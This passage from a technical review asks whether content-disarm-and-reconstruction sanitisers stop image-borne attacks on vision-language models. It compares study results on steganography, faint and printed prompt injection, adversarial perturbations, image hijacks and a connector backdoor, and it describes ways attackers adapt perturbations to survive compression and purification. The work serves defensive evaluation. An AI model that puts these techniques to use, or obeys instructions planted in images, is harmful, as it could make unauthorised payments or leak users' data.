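It is doubtful that the models were reading hidden messages, partly because Pathade did not require a model to carry out the instruction for the result to count as a success. Pathade compared the meaning and keywords of the answers with the hidden instruction, and the lowest of three levels of success was a subtle influence that only careful analysis could detect. A standard this loose can count chance resemblances as successes.

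The control doesn't rule this out. A model that can read a hidden malicious instruction should be able to read a benign one hidden the same way, so the 2.1% is hard to interpret. A better control would be to score answers about unaltered pictures against the same malicious instructions.

Visible text did worse than most of the invisible methods, which is also odd, since these models can read ordinary words in pictures. Pathade trained the neural method against features of the target models, so its results may come from adversarial perturbation, with no message for the model to decode.

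The image-processing results raise further doubts. Compression, noise and rescaling would normally destroy data hidden in an image's lowest binary digits. Yet Pathade reports that this method still succeeded 11.2% of the time after three rounds of all three, more often than the basic version did on untouched images. Some of these successes probably had another cause. Pathade also reports that viewers identified altered images 54.2% of the time and says this did not differ significantly from guessing, but the 95% confidence interval of 51.4% to 57.0% excludes 50%.

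Aggressive JPEG recompression reduced the success rate to 11.7%, and Gaussian smoothing, a blur like the one in Belkind's pipeline, reduced it to 14.2%. These reductions would support reconstruction if the original successes came from hidden messages, but otherwise they are weak evidence of how well CDR removes such messages.

An agent that runs code is a more plausible target, because it can open the image file and extract the bits with a script. Park's experiments show what agents may do with material they extract, though they used code in Word documents. ChatGPT ran such code after someone manually enabled code execution. Pandora, Trend Micro's experimental agent with unrestricted code execution and internet access, ran Python code from a CV and sent sensitive data to an outside server, but only after a user query written to trigger the code.

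Steganography would add another step, since something must first prompt the agent to run the right decoder. The sanitiser has to change the pixel values to protect such an agent, because a lossless copy preserves every bit.

### What CDR vendors claim

CDR vendors now market their products as protection for AI systems. Sasa Software, which sells a CDR product called GateScanner, rates its protection as full against AI-generated malware and partial against hidden prompt injection. The company says CDR can remove metadata, comments, hidden layers and hidden text but leaves visible text alone because it treats that text as legitimate content. It also rates protection against manipulated images as partial, saying that transcoding or recompression changes the pixels and can "break" the manipulation.

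The ratings for hidden text are plausible, because they follow from what a sanitiser removes and keeps. The claim about manipulated pixels needs measurements, because it depends on how much the image changes and how robust the manipulation is. Sasa gives no tests for these ratings. It also advertises prevention rates of up to 99.99% for "undetectable threats" without saying how it measured them. Its examples of these threats are conventional attacks such as ransomware.

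OPSWAT's *Securing AI Data Pipelines and LLM-Powered Applications*, a product brief from another vendor, lists white-on-white text and prompts in image metadata among the threats to AI systems. The product's CDR component removes embedded threats from documents and builds new files, while a separate component uses OCR to find and redact hidden text in pictures. OPSWAT describes the OCR component as a scanner for sensitive data, such as personal and financial details, but a malicious instruction need not contain any. The brief reports no tests against hidden prompts. Its claim that over 99% of threats are identified refers to a third component, which scans files with more than 30 anti-malware engines.

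In *Why AI Frameworks Need Deep CDR™ Technology Now More Than Ever*, OPSWAT founder Czarny makes a broader case for the same CDR product. Czarny argues that attackers feed malware to AI systems inside ordinary files, and that CDR removes scripts, macros and other hidden components before the AI reads them. The article contains no test data and concerns malware, not instructions in pictures. Czarny promises that the rebuilt file "looks the same to the user", so any instruction a user could read in the original picture is still there for a VLM to read.

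## Does text written in the picture survive re-encoding and resizing?

Words written in a picture usually survive reconstruction, because a word stays readable after many of its pixels have changed. A printed letter may cover a hundred pixels or more, and a reader needs only its rough shape. If one letter is illegible, the reader can often work it out from the rest of the word. Hidden data is far more fragile, since one wrong bit can change a hidden letter or stop a hidden program from running.

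CDR's designers try to preserve the visible picture, including any instruction written there in ordinary letters. A CDR system that works as intended therefore passes the instruction on to the model.

### A letter after resizing

Suppose the invoice contains a capital letter 20 pixels high, about the size of a heading on this scan, with black strokes 3 pixels wide on white paper. Belkind's pipeline shrinks the page to 97%, which makes the letter 19.4 pixels high, and then enlarges it to 20 pixels again. Bilinear resizing does the most damage where each new pixel falls halfway between two old ones. At such a spot, a row of pixels across an upright stroke changes roughly like this:

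| Stage | Pixel values, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Original | 255, 255, 0, 0, 0, 255, 255 |
| After shrinking | 255, 128, 0, 0, 128, 255 |
| After enlarging | 255, 192, 64, 0, 64, 192, 255 |

Four of the seven values have moved by about 64 steps, which is more than enough to destroy a message hidden in the last binary digits. The stroke now has soft edges, but it is still a dark line on white paper. Strokes hardly change where the old and new pixel grids nearly line up.

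Even the whole pipeline's typical change of about 6 steps is only about a fortieth of the difference between black ink and white paper.

The model's own resizing is often harsher. Claude's standard tier would reduce the 20-pixel letter to about 17 pixels, GPT-4o to about 14, and LLaVA 1.5 to fewer than 5. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) estimated that current models, if they get one look at a picture and cannot zoom in, begin to misread clean digital text when it is about 5 pixels high. For text filmed on a phone by someone walking backwards, the limit was about 20 pixels. Clean text on a scanned invoice therefore stays well above the limit with most models, but text in a blurry phone photograph of the same invoice may not.

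### Tests on models that can call tools

Chen and colleagues made the most direct measurements by testing image processing against their own attack. In each of 100 trials, a user asked a question about a scanned document to which the researchers had added one line of text. The model had a tool, such as one for paying bills, and was told to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attack counted as successful only if the model called the tool the attacker wanted with exactly the right details, such as the account number and the amount.

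The researchers used the model's responses to improve the wording of the added line over many rounds. They then processed the finished images in two ways that resemble steps in CDR. They converted the original PNG to a JPEG of much lower quality and, separately, halved the resolution and enlarged the picture to its original size. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Processing | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
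|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Resolution halved and restored | 4% | 25% | 57% |

Halving the resolution almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 and cut its success rate by about half on Claude and by a third on Gemini. Each percentage point is one document, so the difference between 24% and 25% is not meaningful, while 4% and 57% are much too far apart to be chance.

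These figures probably overstate how well CDR works. Both steps are harsher than a typical sanitiser's, since a page shrunk to 97% of its size loses much less detail than one shrunk to half. The images were also tuned against unprotected models and not adapted to the processing. An attacker who expected the page to lose half its resolution could design the images to survive that, and nobody has measured how much protection would remain.

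Under the strict definition of success, an attack also counts as a failure if blurring makes the model misread one digit of an account number, even though the model tried to follow the instruction. The misreading helps if the payment then fails, but the blurring hasn't removed the instruction.

Part of the drop may have a cause other than reduced legibility. In a separate test without any image processing, the researchers copied successful lines to other documents, with different user questions. The success rate fell from 47% to 30% for GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% for Gemini. An attack tuned to one page evidently works less often when its surroundings change. Gemini's success rate fell about as much after the move to a new page as after the resolution was halved, so the blurring may have made few of the words unreadable to it.

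Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) tested milder processing on a different task in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*. They used misleading text to make models mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones, or the reverse. They added the text to 200 pictures that two specialised detection models had classified correctly, then either applied JPEG compression at three quality levels or shrank the pictures to 90%, 75% or 50%. The attacks succeeded more often after processing than before. The two detectors also made more mistakes on processed pictures without added text, so compression probably weakened the visual evidence while the words stayed readable. The test involved false labels and answers, with no tool calls, but its lighter settings are much closer to ordinary CDR.

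### How small or blurred can the text be?

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested when models stop being able to read text in images. They rendered each of 1,000 harmful requests from a public test set as black text on a white 1,024 × 1,024-pixel square, at twelve type sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. They also blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged the images with 20-pixel type, and sent the same requests as typed text for comparison. The table shows how often four models gave a harmful answer.

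| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel type | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8-pixel type | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10-pixel type | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20-pixel type | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 20-pixel type, moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| 20-pixel type, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
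| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

For all four models, success rises steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then levels off, so the threshold for reliable reading is about 8 to 10 pixels. Type size includes some space above and below the letters, so this threshold roughly agrees with the 5 pixels that Tang and Shin found for clean text. Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers measured the plain 20-pixel condition twice and got 48.2% and 43.4% for Qwen.

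Moderate blur, which is closer to what a sanitiser might apply, barely affected the results. Heavy blur spread each pixel over a distance that was large compared with the letters, but Mistral and Qwen still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the requests. The judge, another AI model, counted any useful information as a success, so some of these may be answers to requests that the model had only partly read.

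Unlike in the invoice case, the user's message in this experiment told the model to follow the instructions in the picture, so the text in the picture didn't conflict with the user's request. The results therefore show when models can read small text and follow it, but not how often such text would override a user who had asked for something else.

Chen and colleagues varied the type size in their tool-call test, in which the user wanted something else. With 8-pixel type, the attack succeeded in 5% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 47% at the default size, which filled the width of the page. Gemini 3.1 Pro called the attacker's tool in 76% of trials even with 8-pixel type. This may help explain why halving the resolution worked so well for GPT-5.5 and so poorly for Gemini.

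A sanitiser designed around one model's threshold could therefore fail with another. Training can also shift the threshold without changing the model's design. Tang and Shin trained versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on blurred text, and these outperformed much larger models on text of 20 pixels or less. Developers want models that read small print, and each improvement in that ability makes a fixed amount of blurring less effective.

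### Text too faint for people

An instruction can be large enough for the model to read and still escape a person's notice if its colour is close to the background. On 21 October 2025, the browser company Brave disclosed that Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant, was vulnerable to such instructions. Brave had reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, describe a web page with nearly invisible text. When the user took a screenshot of the page and asked the assistant about it, the assistant treated the hidden text as commands and could act on them with the browser's tools.

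The report demonstrates that the attack is possible but gives no success rate. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet first extracted the text with OCR, but could not check because the browser's code is not public. If so, the instruction reached the model as typed text, which Balakrishnan's results suggest is the more dangerous form for some models. The container matters little here because the browser's screenshot is a completely new image file, containing nothing from the attacker's files except what appeared on the screen.

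The effect of fainter text depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues lowered the contrast of the added line of text until it nearly matched the page, the attack stopped working on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it still succeeded in 77% of trials, compared with 85% at full contrast.

Older models responded to faint text as well. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) blended instructions into photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo. Their best camouflaged version succeeded 64% of the time, while other ways of colouring the letters reached at most 25%. In a separate test with brightly coloured text, the attack failed in all 800 attempts at the smallest size and succeeded in 303 of 800 at the largest. The model received each picture without a user request, which makes the attacker's task much easier.

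Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, asked the open model LLaVA-NeXT-72B to identify the breed in 500 photographs of cats and dogs, choosing from four options. Without an attack, the model was right 91% of the time. When faint text was added that changed no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in up to 37.6% of cases. With a limit of 32 steps, the figure was 76.6%.

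Letters this faint may survive Belkind's pipeline, even though the average change it makes to a photograph is nearly as large as their eight steps. The letters change whole groups of pixels in the same direction, whereas much of the damage from processing varies from pixel to pixel and partly averages out over a stroke. Zhu argues similarly, but without testing it, that two known defences, adding random noise and cleaning up the picture with an image-generating model, cannot completely alter the outline of the letters.

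JPEG compression is a more serious threat to faint text, as a small calculation shows. Take an upright stroke 3 pixels wide at the edge of one of JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks. The discrete cosine transform gives the broadest left-to-right pattern in the block a coefficient of

F = √2 · d · (cos(π/16) + cos(3π/16) + cos(5π/16)) ≈ 3.35 · d,

where d is the difference in brightness between the stroke and its background (the sign doesn't matter here). For black on white, d is 255 and F is about 854. For a stroke only 8 steps darker than the paper, F is about 27. With a quantisation step size of 60, the first coefficient becomes 14 and decodes to 840, so almost nothing is lost. The second becomes 0, and with it most of the stroke's shape disappears. With a step size of 40, however, the faint coefficient rounds up to 1 and decodes to 40, which makes the stroke more visible than before.

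Strong compression can remove faint writing while leaving dark writing readable. This is useful where people review the pictures, because it forces an attacker to use writing that reviewers could notice. However, it can also erase pale stamps, pencil notes and the text on faded receipts.

### Printed text that a camera captures

Printing an instruction and photographing it reconstructs the image more thoroughly than any CDR product does. The camera makes a new file with new pixels from the light reflected off the paper, so the visible words are the only part of the attacker's file that can reach the model.

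They often work. The team behind *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* placed printed instructions in the path of a small camera-equipped vehicle that a VLM was steering. They tested six models, all now old, and asked ten volunteers to rate how readable the text was in the camera's pictures, from 1 to 5. Rougher ground shook the camera and blurred the pictures more:

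| Picture | Readability for people | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 93% | 98% | 67% |
| Moderately blurred | 4 | 78% | 75% | 64% |
| Blurry | 2 | 30% | 39% | 25% |

Distance had a similar effect. For GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres, where the volunteers again rated the text 2 out of 5. In this experiment, the attack weakened roughly as the words became harder for people to read, but it still sometimes worked when the volunteers found them barely legible. The researchers counted a success whenever the attacker's target word appeared in the model's output, which is a looser standard than requiring an exact tool call.

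Other researchers have found the same weakness in other settings. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs to steer AI agents in simulated drone landings and driving, and in a real robotic vehicle. *SCAM* (2025) is a large collection of real photographs that contain misleading words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests printed stickers on a household robot, cites *SCAM*'s main result as an average accuracy loss of 26% across 99 models. *SCAM* also found that text added by computer had much the same effect as handwriting in a real scene. Most of the words in *SCAM* were false labels, so the 26% figure measures confusion more than obedience to instructions, but it shows that words still influence models after a camera has captured them.

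### What would stronger degradation cost?

Blurring or shrinking pictures until no instruction is readable could work for an assistant that only sorts holiday photographs, because it doesn't need to read text. An invoice assistant has to read the amount, the date and the account number. An attacker can write instructions in letters of the same size and colour, so any blurring that makes the instructions unreadable would also make those details unreadable.

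The usable range for resizing is narrow. Ordinary 10-point print on this scan is about 18 pixels in size, so a sanitiser would have to shrink the page by more than half to push that print below the 8-pixel threshold, and the supplier's own small print would become unreadable first.

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures how such damage affects legitimate tasks. In a pilot test, six models answered 100 questions that required reading text in a picture. The researchers damaged the pictures in 18 ways, at strengths chosen to make them look about equally bad. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, relative to the undamaged pictures, for six of the 18 kinds of damage.

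| Damage | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels | 45% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Defocus blur | 27% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Lower contrast | 4% |

Software pixelates a picture by shrinking it drastically and then enlarging it without smoothing, so pixelation is the closest match to aggressive resizing. The researchers left it out of their main test because it made characters unrecognisable even at moderate strength.

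The main test used 812 questions, 18 models and five kinds of damage. Under the worst condition for each model, accuracy fell on average to 83% of its normal level for documents, receipts, screenshots and similar material, and to 68% for charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

*A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) reports that models can still answer questions about tables after moderate compression of the table images, but that strong compression removes the detail they need to read the numbers. Pictures that are already poor are more easily harmed by compression. In tests for *Intention-Aware Semantic Agent Communications for AI Glasses* (2026), medium-quality JPEG compression cut the average picture from 81 to 24 kilobytes but lowered accuracy on some blurry images.

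The effect also depends on the model, and compression can help. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested whether models recognise properties of printed type, such as the font. Mild JPEG compression raised GPT-5.2's score from 53.5% to 61.8%, possibly because it smoothed out distracting noise, while Gemini 3 Flash lost 10.2 percentage points under JPEG. Recognising a font is a different skill from reading a word, but the result is a reason not to assume that models always read worse when image quality drops.

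When degradation makes a number illegible, a model may also invent a plausible one instead of reporting a problem, and accuracy figures can hide this. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this behaviour, with 400 test images that include damaged identity cards, receipts and invoices. If blurring causes a model to read an invoice for 1,860 euros as 1,360, the accounts will be wrong even though nobody attacked the system.

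### Unable to read, or unwilling to follow

An attack on a processed picture can fail because the model couldn't read the instruction or because it read the instruction but didn't follow it. Only the first kind of failure can be a result of the image processing. Zhu showed the difference using a picture of a tiger with a short written instruction. All the models tested could report the text, but the smaller ones kept describing the picture, and only the largest ones followed the instruction.

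Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, sorted failed attacks by cause. They chose 50 harmful requests that had worked as typed text and drew them in 6-pixel type. GPT-4o complied with none of them. In 35 cases it could not read the text, in 10 it refused, and in the other 5 it misread the text or gave an irrelevant answer. The researchers then made small changes to the pixels that helped models read the text. The number of unreadable cases fell to 10, but only one attack succeeded because GPT-4o refused many of the requests it could now read, and refusals rose to 28.

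Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse in a similar test with heavily blurred text. Before the pixel changes, it gave an empty response to 39 of the 50 requests and complied with none. Afterwards, empty responses fell to 14 and it complied with 28% of the requests. For many of these, the blur had been the main thing preventing a harmful answer. *Reading Between the Pixels*, an article from Cisco, the researchers' employer, warns that a VLM can read text that remains illegible to people and OCR filters. A sanitiser that checks its output with OCR could therefore clear a picture that still contains an instruction the model can read.

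A model's willingness to follow text in an image can change even when the text stays equally legible. Chen and colleagues' best ready-made lines succeeded in only 6% of trials with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Adapting the wording to each model's responses raised both rates to 47%, although the models could already read the earlier lines. The study also tested warnings to the model and separate OCR readings, which address this willingness, whereas no change to the pixels can control it.

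An operator can ask the model to transcribe a rebuilt test picture to find out whether reconstruction removed the planted instruction or the model ignored it. If the instruction appears in the transcript, it survived reconstruction, even if the model then ignores it and enters the correct amount.

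## Does reconstruction destroy adversarial perturbations?

An adversarial perturbation steers a model through small pixel changes that form no readable text. Lossless reconstruction removes none of these perturbations. A single round of JPEG compression ruins some, but others survive, often because the attacker designed them to withstand it.

### What a perturbation is

Let y be the scanned invoice, x the user's request and t the output that the attacker wants, made up of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on. A VLM writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole output is a product:

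P(t | x, y) = P(t₁ | x, y) · P(t₂ | x, y, t₁) · P(t₃ | x, y, t₁, t₂) · …

The attacker wants a changed picture, y + δ, that makes this probability as large as possible without visibly altering the invoice:

maximise P(t | x, y + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The perturbation δ has one entry for each colour value in the picture. Its largest entry, ignoring sign, is written ‖δ‖∞, and ε is the limit on it. With a limit of 8 steps out of 255, a green value of 168 can become anything from 160 to 176. *Localization then Neutralization* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also gives a universal version, which maximises the probability over many user requests at once, so the attacker does not need to know what the user will ask.

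The invoice has 4.9 million colour values, far too many to adjust by trial and error. The attacker instead uses the model's gradient, which measures how much a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the probability of the target output. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which are public for open models but secret for Claude, GPT and Gemini.

Such small changes have a large effect because they all push in the same direction. The encoder starts with weighted sums of the 768 colour values in a patch. If every weight in such a sum were either 0.01 or −0.01, changing each value by 8 steps in whichever direction increases the sum would raise it by 768 × 8 × 0.01 ≈ 61. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 2. A model can therefore handle camera noise well and still fail on a perturbation that looks no worse.

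### Why compression and resizing can weaken it

Image processing weakens a perturbation by breaking up this coordination. Resizing or blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so changes of +8 and −8 cancel to about 0, but a change of +8 to both remains.

Whether JPEG compression destroys a perturbation depends on the quantisation step size. Suppose a perturbation changes each pixel in a block by +8 or −8 in no regular pattern. The discrete cosine transform spreads these changes over all 64 coefficients, each of which typically moves by about 8. If a coefficient was 0 in the clean picture, a step size of 40 rounds the 8 back to 0, which removes that part of the perturbation. A step size of 10 rounds the 8 up to one whole step, which decodes to 10, so the change survives slightly enlarged. Saving at high quality uses small steps and may therefore remove very little of the perturbation.

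Reducing the bit depth, the number of binary digits per colour value, works similarly. With 4 digits instead of 8, only 16 levels remain, about 17 steps apart on the original scale, and rounding removes most small changes. *Medusa* (2025), a paper on attacks on medical AI systems, adds that random resizing can help because attackers often compute a perturbation for one fixed resolution, and resizing disrupts its spatial structure.

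However, an attacker can make a perturbation from broad, smooth changes instead of fine detail, and these survive averaging and rounding much as written text does.

### The same defence for image classifiers

Long before VLMs, researchers tried this defence on classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2016 study of how JPEG compression affects adversarial images. Feature squeezing, which followed in 2018, uses the processing to detect adversarial images. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the system compares the model's predictions before and after a step that needs little compute, such as smoothing or bit-depth reduction, and treats the picture as suspect if they differ.

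Early results tended to make such defences look stronger than they were. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who computes the gradient through the defence learns nothing from it, which can look like protection. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, credit Athalye and colleagues (2018) with two ways around such defences. The attacker can compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of a step like rounding, and can average over many random versions if the defence involves randomness.

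A recent experiment shows how much difference such preparation makes. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker has already tampered with the component that links the image encoder to the language model, and the picture only has to trigger the planted behaviour. The researchers reduced the bit depth of the attack images and measured the attack success rate:

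| Binary digits kept per colour value | Attacker ignores the processing | Attacker plans for it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 99.0% |

Attackers who prepared for the defence succeeded 82.5% to 93.0% of the time against JPEG compression and 97% to 98% against Gaussian blur. Tampering with the model makes the attacker's task easier, so these rates do not carry over to an untouched model. Still, the defence in the last row of the table stops every attack that took no account of it and almost none that did, which is a strong reason not to judge a sanitiser by unprepared attacks.

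### Image hijacks and self-interpreting images

A perturbation can make a classifier output the wrong label, but an attacker has more to gain from steering a VLM, because it writes text and can issue commands. Two groups described such attacks in 2023, and *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises both. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made images that caused a model to write an instruction in its own answer and then follow it later in the conversation. The user could see the instruction, which limits the danger. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey and colleagues, published in 2024) describes one method that forces the model to output a fixed text whatever the user asks, and another that makes it respond as though someone had typed a prompt chosen by the attacker.

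Hijacks work very well on models whose weights the attacker has. *Localization then Neutralization* reports that re-created hijacks produced a fixed text in 100% of trials with a limit of 16 steps. Another set, meant to make the model write an email command containing the user's own words, succeeded in 67% of trials at 16 steps and in every trial at 32. Such a command could leak private data if the assistant can send email.

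A fixed text is easy to notice, because someone who asks about an invoice and gets an advertisement will suspect something. The team behind *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* therefore wanted answers that fit the question but also served the attacker, for example by adding a positive spin, spam or a web link. They used 15 pictures and three open models, all now old. For comparison, they gave the models an equivalent typed instruction with the clean picture. The table shows how often the answers contained what the attacker wanted:

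| Aim and method | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, perturbation | 51% | 33% | 49% |
| Spam, typed instruction | 36% | 9% | 1% |
| Web link, perturbation | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Web link, typed instruction | 11% | 9% | 1% |

The perturbations worked better than the typed instructions in every row. The researchers suspect that training on picture descriptions suppressed some of the underlying language model's ability to follow instructions, and that the perturbations restored it. These models also failed to recognise plain black words on a white background, so a model can be vulnerable even if it reads text in images poorly. Another AI model rated about 96% of the answers as relevant to the question and the picture.

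The researchers then tested defences on MiniGPT-4, using perturbations meant to make its answers positive in tone. Since 18% of its answers about clean pictures were already positive, a perfect defence would reduce the share of positive answers to about 18%.

| Processing | Perturbation over the whole picture | Perturbation in a visible patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| JPEG compression | 23% | 52% |
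| Gaussian noise | 66% | 55% |
| DiffPure, a purification method | 23% | 25% |

JPEG compression removed most of the effect of the first kind of perturbation but hardly any of the effect of the second. The second kind uses a technique from *Image Hijacks* that attackers can adapt to a defence. A patch is less stealthy because people can see it, but a sanitiser keeps it as part of the picture, and its visibility doesn't help if nobody looks at the invoice. The researchers regard creating an attack that both escapes notice and survives these defences as an open problem.

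The paper reports that Gaussian noise worked about as well as JPEG compression, but this doesn't match its figures, in which positive answers rose from 44% to 66%. The test also covers only one model and the tone of its answers, leaving out the spam and links that would do more harm.

A further experiment used image processing to detect perturbations, much as feature squeezing does. It compared the encoder's output for a picture with its output for a JPEG-compressed copy. On MiniGPT-4, the similarity averaged 0.88 for clean pictures and 0.56 for perturbed ones. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.42 and 0.39, too close to tell clean pictures from perturbed ones. A CDR system briefly holds both the original and the rebuilt picture, so it could make this comparison, but only with a suitable encoder.

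### Ordinary compression against newer attacks

Newer attacks withstand JPEG compression better. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, made commercial models describe one photograph as if it were another. They could not see inside these models, so they computed the perturbations on open models and relied on transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one model also works on another. The table gives average success rates on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for an earlier attack and the researchers' own:

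| Processing | Earlier attack (M-Attack-v2) | New attack (IAU-FOA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 55.7% | 80.3% |
| Bit depth reduced to 4 | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a learned purification method | 29.7% | 58.7% |

JPEG compression at an ordinary quality setting lowered the new attack's success rate by only about five percentage points. The median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, was much more effective and almost matched the learned method. This suggests that sanitisers that smooth the image, as Belkind's does, work better than those that only re-encode it. However, the test images were only 224 pixels wide, so the filter affected a larger share of their detail than it would in a full-page scan.

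These results may differ from the MiniGPT-4 result because an attack built to work on unfamiliar models has to avoid details that only one model responds to, and those may be the details that compression destroys. The attacks in this table were not adapted to the processing, so an attacker who did adapt to it might do even better.

### Purification and token masking

Purification goes further than compression by painting the picture anew. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. DiffPure, from 2022, first adds noise to the suspect picture:

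x(t) = √α(t) · x_adv + √(1 − α(t)) · noise.

Here x_adv is the perturbed picture, and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t, the amount of diffusion, grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise and may remove the perturbation with it. At DiffPure's chosen setting, α is about 0.94. With colour values scaled from −1 to 1, as is usual, the noise typically moves each value by about 32 steps out of 255. That hides a perturbation of 8 steps, but it also hides faint or very small print, which the diffusion model then has to guess.

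Fu and colleagues' own method, DiffCAP, adds noise only until another small dose hardly changes the encoder's output. They compared it with DiffPure and with a JPEG layer whose settings a computer had tuned by training. In one test, LLaVA 1.5 answered questions about text in photographs, and the attacker tried to make its answers wrong. The table gives the accuracy:

| Defence | Clean pictures | Changes of up to 2 steps | Changes of up to 4 steps |
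|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained JPEG layer | 34.6% | 27.2% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.0% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 29.0% | 28.9% |

Without a defence, changes of 2 steps ruined nearly every answer. The JPEG layer did the least damage to clean pictures but became less effective as the perturbation grew. The attack hardly affected DiffPure, but DiffPure cut the model's accuracy on clean pictures by almost half. When the task was to describe photographs, which involved no reading, both purification methods clearly beat the JPEG layer at 4 steps.

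Fu and colleagues also tested DiffCAP against attackers who knew about it and used both of the techniques from 2018. On the same kind of question, with a limit of 8 steps, accuracy was 21.7%, compared with 25.1% for clean pictures that had gone through DiffCAP. DiffCAP did much better than simple processing did in the backdoor experiment, although a stronger attack may exist. Most of these attacks only tried to make answers wrong. In a separate test on MiniGPT-4, the attacker wanted a particular false description. DiffCAP reduced the answers' similarity to that description from 0.73 to 0.47, compared with 0.42 for answers about clean pictures.

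This kind of purification can't be used for the invoice assistant because it damages text. In an example from *Localization then Neutralization*, a user asks for the total price of two bottles of wine on a price list. The correct answer is $249.98, but after DiffPure purified the image, the model answered $233.98.

The same study proposes token masking, which leaves the pixels alone. The researchers blanked out short runs of visual tokens in pictures that carried a successful attack. Most runs made no difference, but a few made the attack collapse, so it evidently depended on a small number of tokens. To find them, the defence gives each token e_j a score:

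s_j = ‖ ∇_{e_j} ‖h₁‖₂ ‖₂.

The vector h₁ is the model's internal state just before it produces the first word of its answer, and ‖h₁‖₂ is the vector's length. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, so the score measures how strongly a small change to the token would alter that length. The defence sets the highest-scoring 5% of tokens to zero, about 13 in a tile of 256, before the model answers.

Masking cut the average success rate of attacks with five different goals, such as hijacking the answer or breaching privacy, from 90.5% to 0% on Qwen2-VL and from 99.6% to 1.3% on LLaVA 1.5. DiffPure reached 0% on both models but raised the average response time from 3.3 to 7.2 seconds, while masking raised it only to 3.5. Masking also left performance on a general benchmark almost unchanged. It was less effective against image hijacks in a patch that can appear anywhere in the picture, up to 14% of which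 still succeeded. When the attacker's text began with the same word as the honest answer, 25% of attacks succeeded.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues did not compare masking with JPEG compression or resizing. They also left adaptive attackers to future work, which is a serious gap given what happened with classifiers. Masking needs the model's gradients, so an operator could add it to an open model but not to Claude or GPT, and a CDR system at the mail gateway could not use it.

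### Do perturbations work on closed models?

Perturbations have mostly failed to make commercial models carry out an exact command. In the tool-call test described earlier, Chen and colleagues also tried three gradient-based attacks that they computed on open models. Two never succeeded, although one of them could change the picture without limit. The researchers built that one themselves to check whether low image resolution was holding the others back. The third, CoTTA, got Gemini 3.1 Pro to make the attacker's tool call in 10% of trials but failed completely on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers' line of written text did far better on all three models.

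Self-interpreting images did not transfer well to a commercial model either. Perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 worked on several other open models, but GPT-4o gave positive answers to 23% of questions about images perturbed to produce such answers, compared with 28% for clean images. The researchers list unknown image processing by the service and differences between encoders as possible reasons.

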